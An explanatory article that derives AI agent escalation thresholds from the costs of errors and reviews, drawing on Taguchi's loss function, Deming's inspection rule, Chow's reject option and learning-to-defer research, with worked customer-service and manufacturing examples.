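# Setting AI agent escalation thresholds from explicit loss functions

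## What is an escalation threshold, and how can losses set it?

An escalation threshold is the level of confidence below which an AI agent hands a case to a reviewer instead of acting on it. An AI agent is a software system, usually running on a large language model, that takes actions as well as giving answers, such as issuing refunds, editing code or ordering spare parts. The reviewer is normally a person, but in some systems it is a stronger and more expensive model. The threshold determines how much work the agent saves people and how many of its mistakes take effect before anyone has checked them.

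OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* treats escalation as a transfer of control. A customer-service agent passes the issue to a human colleague, and a coding agent gives control back to the user. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop where it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent is filing travel receipts when the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it stops and asks whether it should look up the expense policy. An agent that never stopped to ask would eventually do something its user did not want, but stopping at every such point would save nobody any time.

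Agents stop for different reasons. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In 35% of the stops the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, in 12% it lacked a password or other access, and in 11% it asked for approval before taking an action. Requests for approval are the clearest case of escalation, because the agent has an action ready and someone has to decide whether it goes ahead.

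### Cutoffs and categories

Many companies seem to use a single number as the threshold. Elementum AI, a software vendor, gives 0.9 as the common threshold for financial actions. Rezvanjoo (2026) writes in *The Threshold Is a Price, Not a Percentage* that most agent configurations set it at 0.90, so the agent acts above that number and a person gets a message below it. Neither Elementum AI nor Rezvanjoo counted configurations, so we can only guess how common the practice is.

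Using a single threshold for everything is a problem because some errors do more harm than others. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives an example from software that reads invoices and bank statements. Misreading a letter in narrative text is a nuisance, but reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 may send out ten times the correct amount. Lonkar concludes that a universal confidence threshold is "not generally optimal" when fields differ in the consequences of an error, the cost of review or the effectiveness of the reviewer. The paper is purely theoretical, but this point is arithmetic and needs no experiment.

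Other designs don't use confidence. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises its customers to sort agent actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while an operator stays informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. OpenAI recommends involving a person when an agent cancels orders, authorizes large refunds or makes payments, at least until people have more trust in the agent. It also recommends involving a person when the agent fails repeatedly.

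Tiers of this kind reflect how much harm an error would do but ignore how likely it is. An agent that is almost certainly right about a large refund waits in the same queue as one that is guessing. A fixed cutoff has the opposite fault, because it ignores how much harm an error would do. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of an outside program or service by an agent), Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. A cutoff strict enough for those few actions would also hold up many that someone could undo.

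### Deriving the threshold

A rule that accounts for both likelihood and cost needs three quantities. Let p be the probability that the agent's own action in a given case would be right, c_e (the error loss) be the average loss when a wrong action goes ahead, and c_r (the review cost) be the cost of one escalation, including the reviewer's time and the delay. A simple first estimate for the reviewer's time is total review time multiplied by the hourly rate, as *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculated it in a study of content moderation.

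The agent has no direct access to p, only a confidence score. The score can stand in for p only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the agent is right. For example, nine in ten of the cases scored at 90% should turn out right.

The expected loss of a choice is the sum of the losses it might lead to, each multiplied by its probability. Over many similar cases, it is the average loss per case.

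Suppose first that the agent acts. With probability p the action is right and costs nothing. With probability 1 − p it is wrong and costs c_e. The expected loss of acting is therefore

p × 0 + (1 − p) × c_e = (1 − p) × c_e

Now suppose that it escalates. The review costs c_r whether or not the agent would have been right, and a perfect reviewer lets no error through, so the expected loss is simply c_r. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

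c_r < (1 − p) × c_e

Dividing both sides by c_e and rearranging gives

p < 1 − c_r/c_e

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, τ (the Greek letter tau). The agent escalates when p is below τ and acts otherwise.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that under perfect calibration this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost. A lower threshold makes the agent act in some cases where review would have a lower expected cost, and a higher one makes it escalate in some cases where acting would. Rezvanjoo traces the idea to a 1970 rule by Chow for when a classifier should decline to answer.

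An invented example, modeled on a pair of cases that Rezvanjoo also made up, shows how far apart two thresholds can lie. A company runs a customer-service agent, and each review costs it $4. A wrong refund costs $40, counting the money and the cleanup, so

τ = 1 − 4/40 = 0.90

A mishandled account takeover is much worse. A customer reports that a stranger has changed the account's password, the agent treats the message as routine, and the company loses $2,000 on average. For such cases

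τ = 1 − 4/2,000 = 0.998

Suppose the agent is 95% sure of its action in both a refund case and a takeover case. Acting on the refund has an expected loss of 0.05 × $40, or $2, which is half the $4 cost of a review. Acting on the takeover has an expected loss of 0.05 × $2,000, or $100. A fixed cutoff of 0.90 lets the agent act in both cases. That happens to be correct for the refund, but acting on takeovers like this one costs $96 more per case, on average, than reviewing them.

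A fixed cutoff can also be too strict. In Rezvanjoo's own version, a botched refund costs £15 and a review costs £4, which puts the threshold at about 0.73. With a cutoff of 0.90, a refund the agent is 80% sure about goes to a person, and the company spends £4 to avoid an expected loss of £3. It loses an average of £1 on every such ticket.

In the example so far, the agent knows which kind of case it has, but often it does not. Rezvanjoo points out that a ticket that looks like a refund may really be a takeover. Because c_e is the average loss over all errors, it can include the losses from these cases. If 5 in every 100 wrong refunds are really mishandled takeovers, the average error loss is 0.95 × $40 + 0.05 × $2,000, or $138, and these few takeovers raise the threshold for all apparent refunds from 0.90 to about 0.97.

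### Reading a threshold as a price

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs no more than a review, τ is zero or negative and the agent should never escalate. As errors grow more expensive, τ approaches 1 but stays below it as long as a review costs anything. A change in the cost of review moves the threshold more when errors are less expensive. If reviews cost $8 instead of $4, the refund threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.80, while the takeover threshold drops only from 0.998 to 0.996.

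The formula also works in reverse, so anyone who picks a threshold τ implicitly sets the loss from an error at 1/(1 − τ) times the loss from a review. That ratio is 10 for a threshold of 0.90 and 500 for a threshold of 0.998.

The simple rule can check thresholds that people choose by feel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 0.9 for a medical agent and 0.5 for one that summarizes content, because in medicine a missed escalation costs much more than an unnecessary one. The medical threshold should be higher, but under that rule, 0.9 is right only if a medical error costs ten times as much as a review. Even if a doctor's review costs $100, the error would cost only $1,000, which is hard to believe for a serious mistake in a patient's care.

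Language models apply their own thresholds when nobody supplies one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models prediction tasks, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule had been in similar cases. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to implement it or escalate. By varying the stated accuracy, they estimated the level at which each model escalated half the time. When the prompt didn't state the losses from errors and reviews, that level was 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. These thresholds imply that an error is about two times as bad as a review for GPT-5-mini and eleven times as bad for GPT-5-nano. For two other models the estimate was above 100%, which means that, on the fitted line, they would escalate more than half the time even if the prediction were certain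 to be right. These models are no longer current and newer ones may behave differently, but a model with no information about the losses can only guess at them.

When a confidence score is not a probability, the formula does not apply, but an engineer can still use the costs to set the threshold by testing candidates on past cases. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) minimizes the share of cases in which the robot acts wrongly times the cost of an error, plus the share it hands over times the cost of a handover. The paper tested ratios of error cost to handover cost from 0.5 to 20. At low ratios the best policy was to let the robot act every time, and at 20 it was to hand over heavily. Because the score measures uncertainty, the best cutoff fell from 1.0 to 0.236 as the ratio rose. A calibrated probability would give a similar pattern, with no escalation at ratios up to 1 and a τ of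 0.95 at 20.

Because the threshold depends on costs, it has to change when they do. *Value of Information* (2026), a study of agents that decide whether to ask the user another question, found that confidence thresholds worked well when correctly tuned, but that someone had to choose the best value by hand for each combination of task and cost. The paper calls this impractical for real deployments. That seems a fair criticism of hand-tuning, but it applies less to a threshold set by a formula, which can be recalculated without a new round of trials.

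The calculation is this short because it assumes a good deal:

- someone knows the losses;
- the agent's confidence is calibrated;
- the reviewer is always right;
- there is always enough review time;
- each decision stands alone.

### The proposal from manufacturing

In August 2026 the Institute for Supply Management, an American association for purchasing and supply-chain professionals, published an article on the same problem in manufacturing. In *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, Panigrahi (2026) argues that manufacturers have mostly solved the engineering of agents. Their systems can detect a failing bearing, open a work order, requisition the part and rearrange the production schedule. According to Panigrahi, manufacturers lack a sound way to decide when the agent proceeds and when it hands control back.

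Panigrahi warns that if the threshold is too conservative, operators start approving alerts without reading them. If it is too loose, the agent keeps acting after conditions have moved away from those it was trained on, and the deviation builds up until it results in scrap, downtime or a missed order. Panigrahi proposes three zones instead of a single approval gate. The agent proceeds with familiar, low-risk actions, such as routine reorders. It pauses for a quick confirmation when risk or novelty is moderate. When either is high, it escalates the case to a person, who reviews it before anything happens on the factory floor.

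Panigrahi's central claim is that operations leaders should set and own escalation thresholds, because they know what a false escalation costs on a given line and what a missed one risks. Software suppliers and IT departments don't know this. Suppliers want a product that suits many customers, and IT departments care about uptime and security. Panigrahi writes that setting a threshold is "closer to setting a process tolerance than configuring a software parameter." A tolerance is the range around a target within which a part passes without further work, and setting one takes knowledge of the particular plant. An earlier version of the argument, Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Real Bottleneck in Agentic AI Is Not the Model*, uses "quality tolerance" instead of "process tolerance."

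Panigrahi is co-founder and chief operating officer of Grid Raster, which sells a spatial computing platform to manufacturers. It is mildly reassuring that a supplier argues against letting suppliers set the policy, although customers who set it are also responsible when a threshold turns out badly. The article's evidence is thin, consisting of industry surveys and a practitioner's comment. It gives no example of a plant that did better after setting its thresholds this way, and it contains no formula or loss figures.

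Panigrahi names the ingredients of a loss-based threshold but doesn't combine them. The cost of a false escalation is c_r, and the risk of a missed one is c_e. Risk and novelty, the two measures that define the zones, correspond roughly to the size of an error and its probability. The rule τ = 1 − c_r/c_e is one way to combine these quantities.

It is not the only way, because "tolerance" can mean either a cap on the share of wrong actions or a price for each one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an automated judge, JEV, that passes its less confident verdicts to a stronger model. JEV's threshold is the cheapest one that meets an accuracy target, which the paper notes fixes "a tolerance rather than a price for each error." If the error costs were known, the paper adds, the threshold would follow from the cost of a wrong verdict relative to that of escalating. A plant manager could take Panigrahi's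 advice in either sense. The cap is easier to set, since nobody has to say what an error costs. But the customer-service agent could meet a 95% accuracy target with either five wrong refunds in a hundred cases, at $200, or five mishandled takeovers, at $10,000.

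## How do quality engineers derive tolerances and inspection rules from costs?

Quality engineers can calculate a process tolerance from the loss a deviation causes after the product leaves the factory and the cost of correcting it before then. Panigrahi uses this tolerance as the model for an escalation threshold. Engineers can also use costs to work out whether a stream of parts is worth inspecting.

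### A loss for every deviation

Traditionally, a part passes if it falls between a lower and an upper specification limit set by the designer, and fails otherwise. A passing part is assumed to cause no loss, and a failing part a fixed loss, however far outside the limits it lies. Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues, in *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering*, give the example of a resistor that should measure 5 ohms, plus or minus 0.1. A resistor of 5.099 ohms passes and one of 5.101 ohms fails, although they differ by only 0.002 ohms.

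Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer whose work became known in the West in the early 1980s, replaced this all-or-nothing loss with a curve. Joseph (2015) quotes Taguchi's definition of quality as "the loss a product causes to society after being shipped," apart from losses due to the product's intrinsic functions. The loss can include repairs, warranty claims, the customer's wasted time and damage to the environment. Taguchi put it into money with a quadratic loss function:

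L(y) = k(y − m)²

Here y is the measured value, m is the target, and k is a constant that converts the squared deviation into money. A part exactly on target has no loss, and doubling the deviation quadruples the loss.

One known loss is enough to fix k. Maghsoodloo and colleagues use the loss at a specification limit, because customers complain about products there and companies therefore know more about losses at that point than at any other. If Δ is the distance from the target to the limit and A_c is the customer's loss at the limit, then A_c = kΔ², so

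k = A_c/Δ²

A resistor at its 0.1-ohm tolerance limit causes a loss of $0.30, so k is 0.30/0.1², or $30 per square ohm. The resistor that just passes has a loss of $0.294, and the one that just fails has a loss of $0.306.

Switching from a pass/fail view to a quadratic loss can change which supplier looks better. In course notes for Auburn University, Saeed Maghsoodloo compares two makers of television sets. The output voltage should be 115 volts, customers tolerate 20 volts either way, and a set at either limit causes a loss of $150, so the quadratic loss coefficient is k = 150/20² = 0.375. Two of the first maker's ten sets fall outside the limits, compared with one of the second maker's twelve. On the pass/fail view, the average loss per set is $30.00 for the first maker and $12.50 for the second. But ten of the second maker's sets are at least 14 volts off target, and most of those barely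 pass. With the quadratic loss, the averages are $48.79 for the first maker and $99.31 for the second.

Management And Accounting Web describes a similar case at Sony. The color density of televisions from one plant was spread evenly between the specification limits, while that of sets from another plant clustered around the target. Customers were more satisfied with the second plant's sets. This is evidence against treating everything inside the limits as equally good, though it doesn't show that the loss grows with the square of the deviation.

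The quadratic form has a convenient property. If a process has mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely the results spread), its average loss is

k[σ² + (μ − m)²]

The first term is the loss from spread and the second is the loss from aiming at the wrong value. The first maker's sets average 111.9 volts, about 3 volts low, but this accounts for only $3.60 of the $48.79. The spread accounts for the other $45.18. Recentering the production line would therefore help little, so the maker has to reduce the variation or correct individual sets.

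### From customer limits to factory limits

Suppose that a technician can bring a set back to 115 volts for $6 before it ships. Maghsoodloo's rule is to spend the $6 only when leaving the set alone would cost more:

0.375(y − 115)² > 6

(y − 115)² > 16

The factory should adjust any set more than 4 volts from the target. Its own tolerance is 115 ± 4 volts, much narrower than the 115 ± 20 volts that customers accept.

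The same steps give a general rule. Let A_f be the cost of an adjustment in the factory and Δ_f the factory tolerance. At the edge of the tolerance the two choices cost the same, so A_f = kΔ_f². Substituting A_c/Δ_c² for k, where Δ_c is the customer's tolerance, and solving for Δ_f gives

Δ_f = Δ_c × √(A_f/A_c)

For the television, the tolerance is 20 × √(6/150), or 4 volts. As with the escalation threshold, only the ratio of the two costs matters. The tolerance varies with the square root of that ratio, so if adjustments cost four times as much, at $24, it only doubles, to 8 volts.

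The table uses the first maker's ten sets to show what the rule is worth. It counts $6 for each adjustment plus the loss on the sets left unadjusted, and assumes that measuring the voltage is free.

| Sets the factory adjusts | Average cost per set |
|---|---|
| None | $48.79 |
| Those outside 95–135 volts | $15.30 |
| All | $6.00 |
| Those outside 111–119 volts | $4.46 |

Correcting only the sets that a customer would reject removes most of the loss, but it still costs more than three times as much as the best policy, and more than adjusting every set.

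The rule assumes that an adjustment works perfectly. If adjusted sets still varied around the target with a standard deviation of 2 volts, the average remaining loss per set would be 0.375 × 2², or $1.50. Each adjustment would then cost $7.50 in total, and the tolerance would widen to about 4.5 volts. The factory also needs accurate measurements. A guard band allows for measurement error by making the acceptance limit stricter than the specification, but Wheeler (2021), in *Tightened 100-Percent Inspection*, warns that it may cost more than it helps.

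### When one direction costs more

Deviations in opposite directions often do different amounts of harm. Kros and Mastrangelo (1998), in *Impact of Nonquadratic Loss in the Taguchi Design Methodology*, mention containers, where overfilling and underfilling have different costs, and doses of prescribed medicine. Taguchi's function can handle this with a separate constant on each side of the target:

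L(y) = k1(y − m)² when y is at or below m

L(y) = k2(y − m)² when y is above m

The engineer fixes each constant from the loss at the limit on its own side, so k1 = A_1/Δ_1² and k2 = A_2/Δ_2².

If the television is more sensitive to high voltage, so that the $150 loss occurs at 125 volts instead of 135, k2 for the upper side becomes 150/10², or 1.5, while k1 for the lower side stays at 0.375. With the same $6 adjustment, the factory tolerance is still 4 volts below the target but only 2 volts above it. The technician adjusts any set outside 111–117 volts.

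Asymmetric loss also changes where the process should aim. If high voltages do more harm, a factory that can't eliminate variation should aim a little below 115, accepting more small errors on the cheap side in exchange for fewer on the expensive side. Moving the mean down is worthwhile until

k1 × (average shortfall) = k2 × (average excess)

where both averages are over all sets, counting zero for a set that misses in the other direction. At that point a further small shift would add as much loss below the target as it would remove above it.

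Suppose this television's voltages follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 4 volts. The condition then puts the best mean at about 112.8 volts, 2.2 volts below the target. Shifting the mean from the target to this value cuts the average loss per set from $15.00 to $11.25, or 25%, without reducing variation.

Setting the mean at 110 volts instead, the middle of the customer's 95 to 125 volt range, would raise the average loss to $16.14, more than if the designer had ignored the asymmetry and aimed at 115. The right shift depends on the spread as well as the two constants. In this example it is 0.55 standard deviations, so halving the spread would halve the shift, and a process with no variation should aim exactly at the target.

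### Scrap, rework and the price of inspection

A technician can adjust a television, but many parts can't be adjusted, so the factory has to measure them and then either ship or scrap them. In 1987 Kapur and Wang proposed a way to set economic specification limits, which minimize total cost. *Deciding Optimal Specification Limits and Process Adjustments Under Quality Loss Function* (Kao, 2010) describes their model as a sum of three costs: the expected quality loss on the parts that ship, the cost of scrap and the cost of inspection. Tighter limits reduce the quality loss by removing the parts furthest from the target, but they increase scrap.

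If we count costs per part made, the best limits are where shipping a part costs the same as scrapping it. With scrap cost S, the factory should scrap a part when k(y − m)² > S, that is, when it is more than √(S/k) from the target. This is the television rule with scrap in place of adjustment.

Kao uses figures from a Taiwanese manufacturer whose screws should be 20 mm long. The loss coefficient k is 8, scrapping a screw costs 2 and inspecting one costs 0.1, so the limits lie √(2/8), or 0.5 mm, either side of the target. But the machines were cutting the screws too short, and these limits would scrap about seven in ten of the 120 screws Kao lists. Kapur and Wang's model suits such a process poorly because they treat the process as fixed and assume its mean is midway between the limits. Kao drops both assumptions and lets the factory pay to move the mean and reduce the spread. In Kao's solution,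 the mean is almost exactly 20 mm, the standard deviation is 0.2 mm, and these adjustments account for 3.89 of the total cost of 4.31 per screw.

The cost of inspection affects whether inspection is worth doing but not where the limits lie, because the factory pays it for every screw. If the lengths follow a normal distribution centered on 20 mm with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, scrapping the screws outside the limits saves about 0.97 per screw made, far more than the 0.1 that inspection costs. If the standard deviation is 0.2 mm, scrapping them saves less than 0.01, and the factory would do better to ship everything without inspection.

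The limits can be unequal even when the harm is the same in both directions. *Economic Selection of Specification Limits for a Given Target Value* (류, 1989) considers a factory that scraps or discounts parts below the lower limit and reworks parts above the upper one. A screw that is too long, for example, can be trimmed. A cheaper remedy is worth using for a smaller error, so if trimming cost 0.5 and brought the screw exactly to length, the upper limit would be only 0.25 mm above the target, while the lower limit would stay 0.5 mm below it.

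### Inspect everything or nothing

Taguchi's method requires measuring each part, but often a company knows only what share of the parts it buys will be defective. In *Out of the Crisis*, the American statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out when such a company should inspect the parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains his rule with two of his examples.

Let d be the average share of parts that are defective. In Deming's notation, k1 is the cost of inspecting one part and k2 is the cost of repairing the finished product if a defective part gets into it. (These are costs, unlike the k1 and k2 of the asymmetric loss function.) A replacement part costs k. The average costs per part are then

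inspecting everything: k1 + d × k

inspecting nothing: d × (k2 + k)

The company has to replace a defective part either way, so d × k appears in both and cancels out. Inspecting everything is cheaper when k1 < d × k2, or

d > k1/k2

When d is below k1/k2, inspecting nothing is cheaper. The escalation threshold uses the same comparison, but Deming uses one average probability for the whole stream of parts, while an agent can have a different p for each case.

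Deming gives the example of a company that built televisions from integrated circuits. Testing a circuit cost $0.30, and taking apart and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. The actual rate was 0.015%, so each test saved an average of less than half a cent in repairs. The company was testing every circuit and losing almost 30 cents on each one. With 60 circuits in a television, that came to nearly $18 per set.

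In the other example, work passes from one area of a department store to another. Checking a transaction costs $0.25 and correcting a mistake later costs $500, so the break-even error rate is 0.0005. The actual rate was 0.001, so without checks, mistakes cost the store an average of $0.50 per transaction, twice the price of a check.

It may seem odd that the best policy is never to inspect, say, a third of the parts. The reason is that the cost changes in a straight line. If the company inspects a share f of the parts at random, its average cost per part, leaving out replacements, is

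f × k1 + (1 − f) × d × k2

This cost is linear in f, the fraction of parts inspected, so its minimum is at f = 0 or f = 1. Inspecting a third of the parts produces a third of the saving or loss that inspecting all of them would.

The rule applies to one kind of part at a time, and only when replacements are available and the company tests the finished product before passing it on. A defective part must always make the product fail that test, and a good part must never do so. Inspection must also catch every defect, but human inspectors sometimes miss them.

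Above all, the process that makes the parts must be stable, or "in statistical control", meaning that its underlying defect rate stays the same even if the observed rate varies by chance from batch to batch. Engineers check this with a control chart, which plots the observed rate over time against the range that chance alone would produce. In a stable process, one defective part is no evidence about the other parts in its batch, so a sample can't help the company decide which batches to inspect.

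When quality varies between batches, testing a sample can help a factory decide whether to inspect the rest of a batch. Suppose a factory buys circuits in batches of 1,000 and faces Deming's costs of $0.30 per inspection and $30 per repair. Nine batches in ten have a defect rate of 0.1%, and one in ten has a rate of 5%. The average rate is 0.59%, below the 1% break-even point, so a manager who looked only at the average would inspect nothing and pay an average of $177 per batch in repairs. Inspecting everything would cost $300. But if the factory tests 50 circuits from each batch and tests the rest only when it finds a defect, the average cost falls to about $89. The sample catches 92% of the bad batches and triggers unnecessary full inspection for only 5% of the good ones.

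Sampling achieves much less when the supplier is excellent. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, considers a supplier that has delivered a million parts in daily batches of 1,000, with only three defects. The next batch has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. To raise that to 99.9%, the customer would have to inspect 760 parts from the batch and find no defects. Baudin recommends treating any defect as a sign that the supplier's process has changed, and inspecting every part until the supplier has fixed the problem.

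Even when the rule favors no inspection, the company still has to inspect some parts, because the rule needs an up-to-date value of d. SPC for Excel advises inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process is still in control. The other input, k2, can be even harder to estimate. Baudin calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but points out that the main cost of accepting a defective part is the damage to the company's reputation, which is difficult to quantify.

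Some evidence suggests that the rule works in factories. In 1985 Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems and inspection technology, analyzed several manufacturing cases and found that practice agreed with Deming's rule. Companies saved money by inspecting everything where the rule called for it. Deming intended full inspection to last only until the process had improved enough to do without it. In several of the cases the process had still not improved enough after a long time, and Papadakis concluded that full inspection would remain necessary indefinitely. These were selected examples, so they show that companies can apply the rule but not how often it would improve on what they already do.

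### Is the loss really quadratic?

Deming's rule needs no assumption about the shape of a loss curve, because a part is either defective or not. Taguchi's tolerance rule depends on one. The engineer knows that the loss is zero at the target and A_c at the customer's limit, and assumes that it follows a quadratic curve in between. Many other curves pass through the same points. If the loss grows with the nth power of the deviation, the factory tolerance becomes

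Δ_f = Δ_c × (A_f/A_c)^(1/n)

For the original television, with a $150 loss at 20 volts and a $6 adjustment, the results are very different:

| Assumed loss | Loss at 4 volts off target | Factory tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (n = 1) | $30.00 | ± 0.8 volts |
| Quadratic (n = 2) | $6.00 | ± 4 volts |
| Fourth power (n = 4) | $0.24 | ± 8.9 volts |
| Pass/fail | $0 | ± 20 volts |

All four are consistent with everything the engineer has measured. The costs are the same in each row, so the difference comes entirely from an assumption.

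Other authors have found that the choice of loss function matters. *A Note on the Appropriateness of Taguchi's Loss Function* (Chen, 2005) repeated Kapur and Wang's analysis with an asymmetric linear loss and obtained optimal values that "differ greatly" from theirs. Kros and Mastrangelo write that a quadratic loss may be an inadequate substitute for the true loss in many circumstances. *Understanding the Taguchi Loss Function* (Levinson, 2024) calls Taguchi's function "overly pessimistic in the absence of substantial variation" and warns that it may lead to excessive costs.

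These critics disagree about which way to correct the curve. If Levinson is right, the true loss near the target is smaller than the quadratic one, and factories should adjust fewer parts. If the loss is instead linear and equals the quadratic one at the limits, it is larger everywhere between the target and the limits, and factories should adjust more parts. The quadratic curve also has no upper bound. A television 60 volts off target would have a loss of $1,350, which may well be more than the cost of replacing it. Some engineers therefore use curves that level off far from the target.

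The main defense is that the quadratic is a good approximation close to the target. Marinkovic describes it as the simplest function with the desired properties and a meaningful approximation in many situations, while acknowledging that many authors find it unrealistic. The mathematical argument uses a Taylor series, which approximates a smooth curve near a point:

L(y) ≈ L(m) + L′(m)(y − m) + ½L″(m)(y − m)²

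The loss at the target, L(m), is zero. The slope there, L′(m), is also zero because the target is the lowest point of the curve. Only the squared term remains, with k equal to half of L″(m), the curvature at the target. Joseph also justifies the quadratic as an approximation.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't justify everything engineers usually do with the formula. It requires the loss curve to be smooth at the target, which rules out a linear loss because that has a sharp corner there. It also gives the same k on both sides, so it does not justify separate constants k1 and k2. The most serious problem is that engineers usually calculate k from the loss at the customer's limit, where the approximation is likely to be worst, since it is best near the target. If the true loss grew with the fourth power of the deviation, a k calculated at 20 volts from the target would overstate the loss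 at 4 volts by a factor of 25.

Some of the other support for Taguchi is really an argument against pass/fail. *Manufacturing conformity assessment through Taguchi's quality loss function* (1998) compares the quadratic with the traditional "zero defects" cost function and finds it more consistent with modern definitions of quality. Rip Stauffer, who worked at Ford in the 1970s, defended Taguchi in a comment on Levinson's article. Stauffer and some colleagues once built a subassembly from parts that were all within specification but gave the loosest possible fit. It rattled loudly and seized up after about 40 seconds. This story is a good reason to reject zero loss inside the limits, but it fits a linear loss as well as a quadratic one.

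For a particular product, measuring the loss at a second distance from the target would do more to show which curve to use. For the television, the linear curve predicts a loss of $75 at 10 volts off target, the quadratic $37.50 and the fourth power about $9.40. The manufacturer can tell which of the three is closest from even a rough estimate of what sets at that voltage cost in repairs and complaints.

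## How does research on learning to defer derive the rule?

Machine-learning researchers came to an escalation rule through work on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could name a smudged letter, or reject it and leave it for a person to read. C. K. Chow analyzed this choice in 1957, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for making it. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning that dates from 2017, also accounts for how well the person will do with the cases the machine hands over, which Chow's rule leaves out.

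### Chow's reject option

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, and it gives each class a probability. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) states Chow's rule, under which the classifier predicts the most probable class if its probability is greater than 1 − c and otherwise rejects the input.

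The machine should reject when the probability of the top class is below the threshold τ = 1 − c_r/c_e, where c_r is the loss from a rejection and c_e is the loss from an error. With two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the machine should never reject if the loss from a rejection is more than half the loss from an error.

Chow also found a relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Suppose that raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 sends 200 more refunds to a reviewer. Each has a 9% to 10% chance of being wrong, so the change prevents about 19 errors. By adding up such steps, an engineer can work out the error rate at any threshold from the rejection rates, without checking any answers. This works only if the probabilities are accurate.

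The rule depends only on whether the top probability is above the cutoff. If c is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.8, and top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use this to avoid estimating probabilities, which large neural networks often do badly. They train classifiers to predict only which side of the cutoff a case is on, but c is part of the training, so a company would have to retrain them if its review cost changed.

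### When some errors cost more than others

Chow's rule treats every error as equally bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, instead starts from a table that gives a cost for each combination of decision and true state. The best decision has the lowest expected cost. The table below is an invented example for an agent that reads customers' messages and decides whether a stranger has taken over the account. It assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes.

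| Decision | The account is compromised | The message is routine |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the account | $0 | $50 |
| Treat as routine | $2,000 | $0 |
| Escalate | $4 | $4 |

Let r be the probability of a takeover, and suppose for the moment that the agent can't escalate. Locking the account has an expected cost of (1 − r) × $50, and treating the message as routine costs r × $2,000. Locking is cheaper when

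r > 50/(50 + 2,000) = 0.024

In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. The agent should lock the account at a 3% chance of a takeover.

Escalating has a lower expected loss than treating the message as routine when r × $2,000 > $4, or r > 0.002. It has a lower expected loss than locking the account when (1 − r) × $50 > $4, or r < 0.92. The agent should therefore treat the message as routine when r is below 0.2%, escalate when r is between 0.2% and 92%, and lock the account when r is above 92%.

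Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge*, prove this two-threshold rule for a small model that can pass cases to a larger one, and show that it reduces to Chow's rule when the two errors cost the same. No single confidence cutoff can replace the rule here, because the agent has to be 99.8% sure before it treats a message as routine but only 92% sure before it locks an account. Each figure is 1 − c_r/c_e, where c_e is the loss if that action is wrong. Their theorem also gives the review price above which locking or ignoring is always cheaper than asking, which is $48.78 in this example.

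### Act, ask or do nothing

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied the same reasoning to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test system, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could open the calendar and fill in the appointment, ask whether the user wanted help, or do nothing.

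Horvitz assigned each option two utilities (measures of how good an outcome is), one for when the user has the goal and one for when the user doesn't. Plotted against the probability that the user has the goal, each option's expected utility is a straight line. The best option at any probability is the one with the highest line, so the thresholds are the probabilities where the highest lines cross.

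To put invented numbers on this, measure losses in seconds of the user's time. Scheduling a meeting by hand takes 60 seconds and undoing an unwanted appointment takes 90. A question takes 5 seconds if the user wants the meeting and 10 if it is an interruption. With p as the probability that the user wants the meeting, the expected losses are

doing nothing: 60p

asking: 5p + 10(1 − p)

acting: 90(1 − p)

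The software should do nothing below 15%, ask between 15% and 94%, and act above 94%. If the user is busy and an unwanted question takes 30 seconds, it should ask only between 35% and 92%.

An escalation threshold corresponds to the upper of these two. Horvitz's lower threshold matters for agents that can leave a case alone, because a suggestion that is very unlikely to be useful isn't worth a person's attention. The agent he analyzes also has an advantage that most agents lack, because it asks the user, who knows whether they want a meeting.

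### When the reviewer can be wrong

*Predict Responsibly* (2017), by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, introduced learning to defer. Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to each rejection, whatever happens to the case afterwards. In learning to defer, the case goes to an expert who may also get it wrong, so the loss must include the expert's errors as well as the system's.

Let q be the probability that the reviewer's decision in a given case would be right, and suppose that a reviewer's error costs as much as the agent's. The expected loss of acting is still (1 − p) × c_e. Escalating now costs the review plus the reviewer's expected errors:

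c_r + (1 − q) × c_e

Escalating is cheaper when

c_r + (1 − q) × c_e < (1 − p) × c_e

Dividing by c_e and rearranging gives

p < q − c_r/c_e

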